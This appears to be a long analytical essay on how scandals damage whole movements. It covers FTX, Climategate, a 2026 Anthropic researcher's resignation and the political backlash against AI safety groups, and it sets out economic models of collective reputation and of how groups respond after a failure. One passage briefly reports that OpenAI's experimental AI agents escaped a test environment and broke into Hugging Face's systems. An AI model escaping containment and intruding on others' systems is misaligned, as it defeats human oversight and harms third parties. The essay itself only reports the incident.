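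Elites do not always punish the innocent more. The Biden administration knew EcoHealth's partners and spared most of them, and Coefficient Giving continued to fund groups that had taken FTX's money. The Trump administration knew about the same partnerships and closed the whole network. All three knew enough detail to act precisely, but their decisions depended on what they already thought of the field.

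The effect on reputation is easiest to measure in the FTX case, because effective altruism had few powerful enemies before November 2022 and the collapse came as a surprise. The drop in members' satisfaction within a single survey is the clearest evidence of spillover in any of the three cases, though it covers only the movement's own supporters. In the EcoHealth case, the effects of the misconduct and the hostility are too entangled to measure separately.

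The effect of the OpenAI crisis is nearly as hard to isolate. FTX's collapse had already damaged effective altruism's reputation among people who follow technology, and in October 2023, a month before the firing, the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. Critics like him might have attacked effective altruism anyway, but the crisis gave them a second example, which opponents of AI regulation were still using in 2026. Few of their listeners would know that it had little to do with FTX.

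## How opponents used Climategate and the 2026 AI safety debate

Audiences don't always work out for themselves whom to blame for a failure. Sometimes people who already oppose a movement do it for them.

Suppose the valley has a Taxpayers' League that opposes spending £10 million of county money on the dam. The League can use the break-in against everyone who wants repairs. It first draws attention to the break-in and leaves out the Valley Institute's twenty dull reports. It then finds a label, such as "dam fanatics", that covers the burglars, the marchers and the engineers. A columnist and a radio host repeat the label. Finally, a county commissioner refuses to meet "the dam fanatics", and the Institute loses its chance to make its case, even if most residents have never heard the phrase.

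The label creates the kind of broad category that participants judged more harshly in the Barschel experiment. Hearing about one break-in repeatedly can also make it seem like several.

Selection is harder for an audience to correct for. Suppose the League obtains 1,000 of the Institute's emails, and one in every hundred emails between honest engineers looks bad out of context. Even if the engineers are honest, the chance of finding at least one such email is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 per cent, so one damning email is almost no evidence of dishonesty. Fifty would be much stronger evidence, since honest engineers would produce about ten. But residents usually see only the worst few emails and don't know how many the League read.

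### The Climategate emails

In November 2009 an unknown hacker copied more than 1,000 emails and thousands of other documents from the Climatic Research Unit (CRU) at the University of East Anglia, which helps compile the record of global temperatures. The files appeared online less than three weeks before governments met in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate treaty.

Critics said the emails showed scientists faking evidence of warming, suppressing rival research and conspiring to delete messages that people had requested under freedom of information law. In the most quoted email, from 1999, the climatologist Phil Jones said he had used a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperature estimates based on tree rings, which scientists use for the centuries before thermometers, but some politicians took it to mean that temperatures had been falling. After 1960 some of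 these estimates fell while measured temperatures rose, so Jones used thermometer readings for the later years of a graph. Scientists had discussed the mismatch openly in journals. But critics fairly complained that the graph, which appeared on the cover of a report, didn't show readers where the tree-ring data stopped and the thermometer data began.

The charge soon extended to far more people than the emails involved. Four scientists had sent or received about 94 per cent of the messages, but a newspaper columnist popularised the name "Climategate", which turned their correspondence into a scandal about climate science in general. On 2 December, Republicans in the House of Representatives read extracts from eight emails aloud. Senator James Inhofe called for criminal investigations of 17 climate scientists, according to *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz,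 Maibach and colleagues, 2012). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which draws on the work of hundreds of researchers, also faced accusations. Some of its trouble came from its own mistake, a 2007 report that greatly exaggerated how fast Himalayan glaciers would melt, rather than from the emails.

Eight official bodies in Britain and the United States looked into the allegations, and none found fraud or scientific misconduct. The best known was the Independent Climate Change Email Review (2010), which the university commissioned from Muir Russell, a former senior civil servant. Russell's team did not doubt the scientists' rigour and honesty, but criticised their secrecy. Times Higher Education's *Opacity of UEA's actions contributed to Climategate scandal, says Russell report* (2010) quotes the finding that CRU had been "unhelpful and defensive" in response to reasonable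 requests for information, and that this had helped create the conditions for the campaign against it.

Sceptics rejected the inquiries. Montford argues in *Climategate Inquiries* that the three main British ones were hurried, had unclear terms of reference and were too close to the people under investigation. One complaint is that the Royal Society let CRU suggest which of CRU's papers a panel should examine. That is a real weakness, and the university itself had set up two of the three inquiries. These problems matter less for the American government agencies that also found no misconduct.

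### Trust in scientists after Climategate

Leiserowitz and colleagues surveyed 2,164 American adults in autumn 2008 and another 1,001 around the start of 2010, several weeks after the Climategate story broke. They also report some figures from May 2011.

| Share of American adults | Autumn 2008 | January 2010 | May 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say global warming is happening | 71% | 57% | 64% |
| Say humans are the main cause | 57% | 47% | 47% |
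| Are somewhat or very worried | 63% | 50% | 52% |
| Trust scientists on global warming | 83% | 74% | 76% |

Only 29 per cent of people had heard of the emails by January 2010, and about a quarter had followed the story at all. Of those who had, 53 per cent said it had lowered their trust in climate scientists, 43 per cent said it had made no difference and 5 per cent trusted them more.

The answers depended heavily on politics. Among people who followed the story, 80 per cent of conservatives said they trusted scientists less, compared with 9 per cent of liberals. Leiserowitz and colleagues also measured broader values, such as whether people thought the government interfered too much in their lives. Age, sex, education, income and race together explained about 1 per cent of the variation in lost trust, political outlook explained 37 per cent, and values explained 47 per cent. These results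 come from fewer than 300 people, but a 71-point gap is far too large to be chance.

By rough arithmetic, the emails probably can't explain the whole decline. If a quarter of adults followed the story and 53 per cent of those lost trust, about 13 per cent of all adults lost trust because of it. To produce a nine-point fall, roughly two thirds of that group would have had to switch from trusting scientists to distrusting them. But most of the group were conservatives, many of whom probably distrusted climate scientists already. People are also poor judges of what changed their minds, so a long-time sceptic could sincerely name the emails as a reason.

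Polls had shown belief in global warming falling since spring 2009, months before the theft. Unemployment had risen from 6.6 to 10 per cent, and newspaper coverage of climate change had dropped to about a third of its 2007 peak. Leiserowitz and colleagues conclude that the scandal "deepened and perhaps solidified" the decline, a modest claim that seems about right.

Jon Krosnick, who studies public opinion at Stanford University, thought even this was too much. Big Think quotes him as saying that "the scientific community is overreacting" and that a sharp fall in trust was very unlikely. He blamed lower belief in warming on people noticing cooler weather. But Krosnick based this on thirty years' experience of how slowly opinion moves, and had not surveyed people since 2009.

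### How long the public paid attention

William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google searches to measure how long public interest in Climategate lasted. Kelly (2014), in *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science*, reports that searches for "climategate" halved every six days and fell to 10 per cent of their peak after 22 days. Interest in the golfer Tiger Woods's affairs faded at the same rate that winter, although far more people had searched for news of them.

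Searches for "global warming hoax" and similar phrases jumped briefly after Climategate, but were higher in the year before the scandal than in the year after. They were also more common in Republican states. Anderegg concluded that scientists were wrong to think such events had permanently damaged public trust.

The search data don't really support a conclusion about trust. As Carbon Brief points out, someone who searches for a hoax may want evidence of it or a rebuttal. People can also stop searching because they have made up their minds. In the surveys, trust had recovered only slightly by May 2011, from 74 to 76 per cent, which could be chance. Attention had gone within a month, but some of the distrust may have remained among conservatives.

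Opponents kept writing about Climategate after the public had lost interest. DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014) describes a study that compared searches with posts on sceptical blogs and found that the bloggers' fascination was still growing. Opponents could therefore bring up Climategate whenever a new dispute began.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The CRU scientists had at least been secretive, but in 2026 opponents of AI regulation attacked AI safety groups after an event in which a comparable failure is hard to find.

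On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than one in ten.

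Fortune (2026) noted that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023. This time more than 100 million people saw it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) attributed the panic partly to the public learning that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Duncan's *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026) reported that more than two dozen members of Congress called for action.

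Public concern had other causes too. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its experimental AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A week later about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Shortly after Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a slower pace. He offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company and named METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, as a possible choice.

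Opponents attacked almost at once. A senior Pentagon official called the warning a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. By 10 September, Bolt (2026) had written on the conservative site Townhall, in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, that the story had become more complicated. Critics then used the label "effective altruism" to link Coxon to METR, the letter and dozens of charities.

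Officials soon joined the criticism of effective altruism. In mid-September a Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared the post. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, called the philosophy "dangerous". Forlini (2026) describes the campaign in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* as a way to discredit wider anxiety about AI before it could lead to legislation. President Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax.

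### Tyler Johnston's analysis of the attacks

*Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) gives the most detailed description of who spread the attacks. Tyler Johnston runs The Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI companies, so he is on the side that the accounts he studied were attacking.

Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and to identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. People had made all nine arguments before Coxon resigned, but each became much more common immediately afterwards.

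Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the AI industry or the government. Those linked to the industry included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this political work. Its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote the 2023 manifesto against "existential risk". Other busy accounts belonged to the White House and to *All-In*, a podcast with White House ties. Johnston also found prolific critics with no known industry ties, including some on the left who dismissed talk of danger as marketing by AI companies.

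The analysis is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest took part, but much weaker evidence that they were responsible for most of the backlash, because Johnston chose accounts because they had promoted the attacks. Suppose 5,000 accounts criticised effective altruism that month and 100 of them had industry ties. A researcher looking for the most prominent critics might choose 50 accounts, find that 30 had ties, and conclude that the industry was behind the campaign, although only 2 per cent of all the critics had ties to it. That 2 per cent could also understate the industry's influence, since those 100 accounts might have had most of the readers. A random sample of critical posts, weighted by how many people saw each one, would help to settle this.

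The sudden rise in posts doesn't show coordination either. Thousands of strangers post about an earthquake within the same hour because they all felt it. Identical wording, payments or leaked instructions would be better evidence. The clearest case of one participant amplifying another is when the White House publicly shared a Pentagon post.

### The critics' case

The critics think the AI safety movement is the coordinated side. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the conservative student newspaper The Stanford Review, describes "a premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-enforced slowdown. Wang claims that a network of charities, researchers and political committees used the Hugging Face incident, the open letter and Coxon's resignation to gain influence. Wang supports this with funding records and career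 histories, but some of these links are stronger than others.

| Link that Wang reports | How well it supports the charge |
|---|---|
| Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the open letter | The letter itself acknowledged their help. That doesn't show that they persuaded 1,300 employees to sign. |
| Page Hedley of Guidelight spoke at an effective altruism conference and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund | Hedley has real ties to effective altruism. But he worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, and the fund collapsed in 2022. |
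| Steven Adler of Guidelight worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder Wang calls an effective altruist | This is weak, because the institute exists to promote technological progress. |
| Adler donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds | He and Anthropic supported the same cause. The money came from Adler and did not go to him. |
| Two members of Congress who introduced AI bills on 23 July had accepted donations from Anthropic | Companies can't legally donate to federal candidates, so the money must have come from employees or a committee they fund. |

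The order of events is also evidence against a single plan. Ted Lieu, one of the two members of Congress, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident and five days before the letter appeared. He cited the incident as his reason. The other bill, Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, was an amended version of an earlier bill. Campaigners may well have taken advantage of the incident, as campaigners usually do, but they didn't cause OpenAI's agents to escape.

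Wang's method would find links almost anywhere. For example, Peter Thiel, whose venture fund has invested in AI companies, co-founded The Stanford Review in 1987. A chart could easily connect Wang's article to the industry through him, but that connection would not be evidence about whether the article is right.

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long wanted to build human-level AI, makes a better argument about Coxon himself in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon was worried about AI before working on it. Coxon reportedly received $20,159 in 2022 from a scholarship programme funded by Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, effective altruism's largest donors. Goertzel admits that the exact figure is "online gossip" and accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere.

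If Goertzel is right, the resignation is weaker evidence than many readers thought, because a researcher who was already frightened when he joined a laboratory tells us less about it than one who became frightened by what he saw there. But Coxon gave up company shares that he would have owned two months later, so he probably meant what he wrote. His past is also irrelevant to Hubinger's reply, which confirmed that at least one senior person at Anthropic shared the fear.

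The attacks on METR followed a similar pattern, with a strong accusation and a weaker one that was easier to defend. On 14 September Bass (2026), a commentator on X, called for Congress to investigate and wrote that the evaluator was "on Anthropic's payroll". By Bass's own account, the connection is much less direct. Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares whose value had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion, and it funds organisations that fund METR. This doesn't put METR on Anthropic's payroll, but it could still be a conflict of interest, since METR's backers gain when Anthropic does well.

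In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) criticizes METR without alleging a plot. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in the same building as some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any power METR has. These are good reasons to want a regulator as well, whatever one thinks of effective altruism.

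The critics are right that much of the field depends on a few donors and that its members know one another. Duncan, who is hostile to the community, describes it as a social scene and "not a secret society". If three groups funded by the same foundation all warn about AI, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups.

But we can't tell from shared funding which way the groups are biased. Bass thinks the Anthropic shares lead these groups to exaggerate the danger. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future over to AI. These can't both be the main effect of the same money. Critics could use the movement's finances to support either charge, depending on what they already disliked about it.

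### Hostility without a misstep

Coxon broke no law, and his warning had not proved false. If opponents attacked effective altruism, METR and the rest of the movement anyway, a real failure probably doesn't cause all of the hostility that follows it.

Suppose the Taxpayers' League publishes 20 attacks on the dam groups in an ordinary month and 100 in a month when the county votes on repairs. If the break-in happens just before a vote and the League publishes 110, it would be wrong to blame the break-in for all 90 extra attacks, because the vote accounts for about 80 of them. Both real cases fit this pattern, in which attacks peak when a decision is near. The CRU emails appeared just before the Copenhagen summit, and the attacks on effective altruism came as members of Congress were calling for regulation.

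Hostility to AI safety groups was also well established by September 2026. Zeff (2025) reports in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that White House adviser David Sacks and OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, suggested in October 2025 that some of these groups were serving their own interests or those of hidden billionaires. Critics had also blamed the movement's rhetoric for the April attack on Altman's home.

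The September attacks are an imperfect test because the movement's earlier failures made them easier. Goertzel reminds readers that Bankman-Fried came from effective altruism, and Wang mentions FTX by way of Hedley's former employer. Without FTX and the OpenAI board crisis, critics might have needed a different label, or the one they used might have done less harm. Critics can therefore use a failure in attacks years later, even if it isn't the reason for those attacks.

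Some of the hostility toward the people raising concerns also came from those who partly agreed with them. According to Duncan, Elon Musk called the Coxon affair a "psy-op", yet Johnston lists Musk, along with Amodei and Altman, among the company leaders who supported finding ways to pace AI development.

### Public concern and legislation by December 2026

The attacks did not noticeably reduce public concern in their first weeks. A Politico poll that Forlini cited on 23 September found that 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. According to Johnston, the polling firm Blue Rose Research found that AI had gained more importance to the public in one week than in the previous year. Concern might have risen further without the attacks.

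One reason may be that few Americans knew what effective altruism was, so hearing that a warning came from effective altruists gave them no obvious reason to reject it. The label would have meant more to officials, investors and journalists, but no published poll seems to have measured their reaction.

It is less clear whether the public's concern lasted until December. Searches for Climategate suggest that attention to a single event can disappear within weeks, but AI stayed in the news, unlike the CRU emails.

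Congress does not appear to have passed either of the July bills by early December 2026, and in September Trump rejected the idea of an international slowdown. These outcomes are poor evidence that the attacks worked, because most bills never become law and the administration had opposed AI regulation long before Coxon resigned.

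## Why a group's bad reputation can outlast the offenders

Critics of AI safety groups were still citing FTX in 2026, almost four years after it collapsed and long after Bankman-Fried had lost any role in effective altruism. Such reminders are one reason a bad reputation can outlast the people who earned it. Another possible reason, which economists have studied, is that suspicion changes how new members behave, so the group continues to deserve its reputation after the offenders have left.

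Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, wanted to explain why corruption persists in some countries and not in others. He thought it futile to blame particular cultures and showed that a group's history could be enough to explain the difference. His explanation requires outsiders to know something, but not everything, about each member's past. With full knowledge they would judge each person individually and ignore the group, and if they knew nothing, no member would gain by behaving well.

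### One bad year in the valley

Suppose 100 people campaign about the dam, and each applies to a different funder every year. The funder offers either a large grant to spend freely or a small one with strict checks. A share a of the campaigners are honest and never fiddle their expenses, a share b are dishonest and always do, and the remaining share c are opportunistic and do so when it pays. Each campaigner stays for another year with probability s, and newcomers with the same mix of types replace those who leave. If an applicant has ever cheated, the funder finds out with probability x. Funders can't tell how long anyone has been campaigning.

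Let a = 0.5, b = 0.1, c = 0.4, s = 0.9 and x = 0.5. Funders give a large grant only if they think the applicant is more than 80 per cent likely to spend it honestly. This is sensible if, compared with giving a small grant, they lose four times as much from a large grant spent dishonestly as they gain from one spent honestly.

In a normal year, 90 of the 100 campaigners behave honestly, including the opportunists. Of the ten dishonest campaigners, one has just arrived and has no past to discover. The other nine have cheated before, but a funder misses this half the time, so on average 5.5 of the ten look clean. A campaigner with a clean record therefore has a 90 / 95.5, or 0.94, chance of behaving honestly, and gets a large grant.

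Then the auditor goes on leave for a year, and all 40 opportunists fiddle their expenses. When the auditor returns, those 40 have no reason to stop. In this version of the model, a second offence doesn't make discovery any more likely, so it can't harm their records further.

In year 1, 36 of the 40 opportunists remain, and 18 of them look clean. Four new opportunists have replaced those who left. Even if all four act honestly, only 54 people are honest in practice, and 23.5 cheats (the 18 opportunists plus 5.5 others) look just like them. Trust in a clean record falls to 54 / 77.5, or 0.70, and funders stop giving large grants to anyone.

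The general formula for trust t years after the bad year, if every new opportunist behaves, is:

N / (N + b(1 − sx) + c(1 − x)sᵗ), where N = a + c(1 − sᵗ)

N is the share of people who behave honestly, made up of the honest campaigners and the opportunists who arrived after the bad year. The term b(1 − sx) is the share who are dishonest but look clean. The last term, c(1 − x)sᵗ, is the share who cheated in the bad year, have not left and still look clean. This share shrinks every year as people leave.

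| Year | Newcomers behave (x = 0.5) | New opportunists cheat (x = 0.5) | Newcomers behave (x = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

In the first column, trust passes 0.8 in year 6 and continues to rise. A single bad year would then deprive all the campaigners, including those who arrived after it was over, of large grants for five years. Whether trust recovers like this depends on what the new opportunists do.

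### Why newcomers cheat too

Suppose a large grant is worth 1 unit more to a campaigner than a small one, and falsifying expenses is worth 0.3 units a year. Campaigners value anything a year away at 0.8 of what it would be worth now, partly because they are impatient and partly because they may have left by then.

In normal times, an opportunist who stays honest gets the large grant every year, which is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 5. One who cheats every year gains 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 from the cheating itself, 1 from this year's large grant, and 2 rather than 4 from later ones, because funders discover the cheating half the time. The total is 4.5, so an opportunist does better by staying honest.

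An opportunist who arrives in year 1 can't expect a large grant before year 6, even if every other newcomer is honest. Large grants from year 6 onwards are worth only 0.8⁵ × 5 = 1.64 in year 1. An opportunist who cheats gains 1.5 from fiddling and still keeps half the value of the later grants, for a total of 2.32, so the four new opportunists cheat.

As a result, the number of cheats does not fall. Those who arrive in year 2 also face a wait of at least five years and make the same choice. Eventually nobody who campaigned in the bad year is left, but 40 opportunists still cheat on their expenses and trust stays at 0.65. In Tirole's words, new generations suffer from the "original sin of their elders". The funders are right to be suspicious, because half the campaigners do cheat.

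### What lets a group recover

Better information can prevent the trap by letting funders tell offenders apart from everyone else and punish only the offenders. If funders discover past cheating 90 per cent of the time, only 3.6 of the 36 remaining offenders look clean in year 1. Trust in a clean record is then 0.91, so honest newcomers get large grants immediately. Even if every new opportunist cheated, trust would be 0.84, which is still high enough for large grants.

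With x = 0.8, the outcome depends on what newcomers expect of one another. Trust in year 1 is 0.84 if they behave and 0.78 if they don't, so either expectation can prove correct. Kim and Loury (2018), in *Collective Reputation and the Dynamics of Statistical Discrimination*, found a similar pattern in a model of employers who doubt the skills of a group of workers. A group with a moderately bad reputation can recover if its members all believe it will. A group whose reputation is below a certain point is in what Kim and Loury call a "reputation trap", where even shared optimism is not enough because employers would take too long to notice any improvement.

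The wait gets longer the further a group has fallen. In Kim and Loury's model, it is the natural logarithm of (h − r) / (h − k), divided by the rate at which members are replaced. Here h is the share of newcomers who acquire skills during a recovery, r is the share of skilled members at the start, and k is the share employers require. If 10 per cent of members leave each year, h is 0.9 and k is 0.8, a group that starts with r at 0.7 needs about seven years, and one that starts at 0.5 needs about fourteen.

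Trust recovers sooner when turnover is faster. If 30 per cent of the campaigners left each year instead of 10, trust would pass 0.8 in year 2, provided the newcomers behaved. Funders could also ask when each applicant started campaigning. Kim and Loury point out that if employers can see when someone joined, the group's earlier record stops affecting that person. A young organisation with new staff may therefore benefit from making its age obvious.

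A short crackdown on cheating wouldn't restore the reputation of the valley's campaigners. An opportunist who expects trust to return in m years gains from staying honest only if 0.5 × 0.8ᵐ is greater than 0.3, so m can be at most two. Strict audits would have to stop opportunists cheating in years 1, 2 and 3 before newcomers would stay honest without audits. Tirole suggests that this is why brief campaigns against corruption often achieve little. Small amounts of help can also fail. In Kim and Loury's model, a training subsidy below a certain size makes the group slightly more skilled but leaves it in the trap.

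Tirole also considers a company that could fire all its workers, including the honest ones. If the company has tolerated poor work for years, this may be its only chance to recover. A movement has no employer who could dismiss all its members.

Recovery is also harder when audiences set strict standards. *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (2023) models a population in which players decide whether to cooperate with groups. When players judge groups strictly, very few groups count as good, so a player with a bad reputation rarely gets the chance to improve it by cooperating with a good group. With 60 players and groups of ten, the expected recovery time under some strict rules was more than ten trillion rounds. Real audiences are much less mechanical, but if they distrust anyone who works with a distrusted group, suspicion could last a long time.

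However, making recovery easy has a drawback. *Governance, reputation, crises and recovery* (2026) models companies that can repair their reputations through reform, and finds that this option always weakens their incentive to behave well in the first place.

### When conditions change

In Tirole's example, conditions return to normal after one bad year. In *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation*, Levin (2009) lets the difficulty of behaving well drift up and down at random and allows workers to repair a bad record. Employers pay more to workers with good records, but only if they think a good record is evidence of good behaviour.

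Levin illustrates this with malpractice lawsuits against doctors. If patients believe only careless doctors get sued, a lawsuit is very damaging, so doctors take care to avoid one. If patients believe all doctors get sued, a lawsuit does less damage and doctors have less reason to be careful. The group's reputation therefore affects how much each member gains from their own good reputation.

For this reason, a respected group can keep behaving well under conditions in which a distrusted group would not start. Suppose members of a respected group behave well until the effort required rises above 6, while members of a distrusted group start only when it falls below 3. If the effort required is 4, two groups with the same kinds of people will behave differently because of their histories. A reform that reduces it from 5 to 4 will not change the distrusted group's behavior, and observers may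 wrongly conclude that its members can't improve.

Levin's model gives more reason for hope than Tirole's in one respect, because a large enough improvement in conditions gets any group out of the trap. It also suggests that good reputations protect groups against temporary trouble. If funders rewarded exaggeration for a year, a movement with a strong record might survive, but a distrusted one might not recover even after the funders stopped.

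### How a shared reputation can improve behaviour

The trap in Tirole's model exists partly because outsiders learn only about bad behaviour. In *Collective Quality*, Fleckinger, Mimra and Zago (2024) study the opposite case, in which experts or awards sometimes identify good work but nobody identifies bad work. Champagne producers, who share a name and compete for good reviews, are roughly in this position.

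Suppose customers pay 100 for a bottle that a critic has praised, and critics praise half of all good bottles. If a producer's unpraised bottles sell for 80 under its own name, praise adds 20, so making a good bottle raises the producer's expected income by only 10. If they sell for 50 under a name shared with other producers, praise adds 50, and making a good bottle raises expected income by 25. Careless producers lower the value of the shared name, which gives efficient ones more reason to stand out. Fleckinger and colleagues show that total quality can be higher as a result. But the most efficient producers would still earn more alone, so the group tends to break up unless its members pay one another to stay.

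Neeman, Ory and Yu (2016), in *The Benefit of Collective Reputation*, find that sharing a reputation can help firms even when customers learn about both good and bad results. In their model, two firms share a brand and customers remember only the last two sales. The shared brand can help when failures are especially revealing and firms start with a poor reputation. A lone firm that fails may give up because customers already consider it incompetent. If it shares a brand, customers can't be sure which firm failed, so it still has something to gain from doing better.

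The shared brand can also help when successes are especially revealing and firms start with a good reputation. A lone firm may then stop trying for a while, knowing that one success will restore its name. A firm in a group can't count on this as easily, because customers may credit its success to its partner. In both cases the benefit disappears if firms care a lot about the future, because they then prefer to rely on each other's later efforts. *Sustaining Group Reputation* adds that groups can share information and punish their own members, which individuals can't do.

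Tirole's model is probably still the closest to a risk-concerned movement's position, because journalists report a break-in or a theft but seldom report that a charity's accounts were in order. Groups that publish work that experts can check may be closer to the Champagne producers, because outsiders can sometimes recognise that the work is good.

### How well the trap describes movements

The trap requires many people who would offend if honesty stopped benefiting them, and most campaigners are not like that. Residents' suspicion doesn't turn a River Watch marcher into a saboteur. If only 5 of the valley's 100 campaigners were opportunists and 85 were honest, the bad year would reduce trust from 0.94 to 0.92, and funders would carry on as before. If newcomers don't respond, suspicion fades as offenders leave, as in the first column of the table.

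Exaggeration is a more plausible route into the trap than violence or fraud. If officials halve every estimate they hear from dam campaigners, an engineer who honestly reports a 10 per cent risk may expect them to act on 5 per cent, and so might be tempted to say 20. Anyone who checked that figure would find that the officials had been right to halve it. No study cited here tests whether this happens in movements, but exaggerating requires much less dishonesty than embezzlement.

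A group's reputation could also stay bad because its careful members leave. If 30 of the 50 honest campaigners stopped calling themselves dam campaigners after the bad year, trust in the rest would fall from 0.70 to 0.51, although nobody had changed their behaviour. Some people who work on AI safety have stopped calling themselves effective altruists. This may protect them but harm the reputation of those who keep the label.

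Real audiences also forget. Pereira and Waterbury (2019), in *Do Voters Discount Political Scandals over Time?*, studied scandals involving members of the US House of Representatives, starting from a list of 246 cases between 1972 and 2010. For most scandals, members who stayed in office lost votes only if the news broke within twelve months of the next election. Sexual scandals did lasting damage, probably because they received more media attention. These results concern the offenders themselves, but it would be surprising if voters forgave a politician within a year and still held the same scandal against uninvolved colleagues for a decade.

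But forgetting does not always help the innocent, because audiences may forget who did something and still remember what sort of person did it. In Tirole's model, forgetting names is like reducing x, because funders recognise fewer of the offenders. If x were 0.2 instead of 0.5, trust would be 0.59 in year 1 and would not pass 0.8 until year 11, even if every newcomer behaved. A resident who remembers only that "some dam people" wrecked the control room has less reason to trust River Watch than one who remembers that Dam Alarm did it.

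Opponents can slow forgetting by repeating the story, as bloggers did with Climategate long after most people had stopped searching for it. But Mitchell (2014), in *Here Today, Gone Tomorrow?*, tested how people judged a candidate as a campaign went on, and found that repeating a scandal eventually made almost no difference, though coverage with new details could extend the damage. Court cases, inquiries and leaked messages can supply such details for years, and so can a second failure that seems to resemble the first.

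## Condemning, expelling or keeping silent after a failure

A group that publicly denies any part in a scandal gives journalists a new detail to report, which can keep the scandal in the news. Silence is also risky, because people who already suspect the group may take it for approval. River Watch faces this choice on the morning after the break-in at the dam.

| Response | What residents learn | How it can backfire |
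|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing directly | Residents who already suspect River Watch may think it approves of sabotage |
| Denial of ties | Whether River Watch knew the culprits, if anyone can check | Some residents hear of a possible link for the first time, and one forgotten link makes the group look dishonest |
| Condemnation | What River Watch wants people to think it believes | A group that secretly approved would say the same, and radical supporters may leave |
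| Expulsion | That River Watch will give up members to enforce a rule | It can look like a confession, and the people expelled may start a group with fewer restraints |
| Independent inquiry | What someone with less reason to lie has found | The story lasts for months, and the report may contain something embarrassing |

Denial, condemnation and expulsion are all forms of distancing, which means publicly separating one's group from an offender.

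An inquiry achieves little if residents expect it to clear River Watch whatever the facts are. Suppose a resident thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that River Watch helped with the break-in. An investigator chosen by River Watch might clear 95 per cent of innocent groups and 70 per cent of guilty ones, so a favourable report would lower the resident's estimate only to about 16 per cent. If the investigator cleared 20 per cent of guilty groups instead, the estimate would fall to 5 per cent. Critics made this kind of complaint about the Climategate inquiries that the university itself had set up.

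*Contextual Factors Surrounding Reputation Damage with Potential Implications for Reputation Repair* (Rhee and Valdez, 2009) proposes that outside parties affect how hard it is for a company to repair its reputation. The paper offers a theory about offenders and does not test whether an inquiry helps a bystander. The evidence on denial and condemnation is better.

### When a denial harms the denier

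*When Will a Brand Scandal Spillover and How Should Competitors Respond?* (Roehm and Tybout, 2006) reports three experiments on how one brand's scandal affects its competitors. According to a summary in *Rival Brands' Response Strategies to Mitigate the Negative Spillover Effects* (Arway, 2019), a scandal affected beliefs about a whole category, such as hamburger chains, when the offender was a typical member of it. It spread to a particular competitor when people had both brands in mind and thought the scandal at one revealed something about the other. People who had first considered how Nike and Reebok differ thought Reebok less likely to be involved in a pollution scandal like Nike's.

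A denial helped a competitor that people already suspected, but made them think worse of one they didn't. Roehm and Tybout write that "denial will boomerang if no spillover has occurred." For example, a customer who had never wondered whether Reebok pollutes rivers would start to wonder on hearing Reebok deny it, and might assume that a company wouldn't deny something nobody had accused it of.

Dan Laufer and Yijing Wang, who studied real corporate crises, give similar advice in *Report offers advice for avoiding 'crisis contagion'* (2017). They tell companies to first check social media to see whether people are linking them to the crisis. A company that is already being linked to it should deny involvement and clearly explain why it isn't involved, while one at little risk should stay silent. Borah and Tellis, who studied car recalls, recommend more caution. They advise rivals similar to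 the affected brand to avoid comparisons and keep a low profile, according to the American Marketing Association's *Brands may suffer impact from rivals bad press* (2017).

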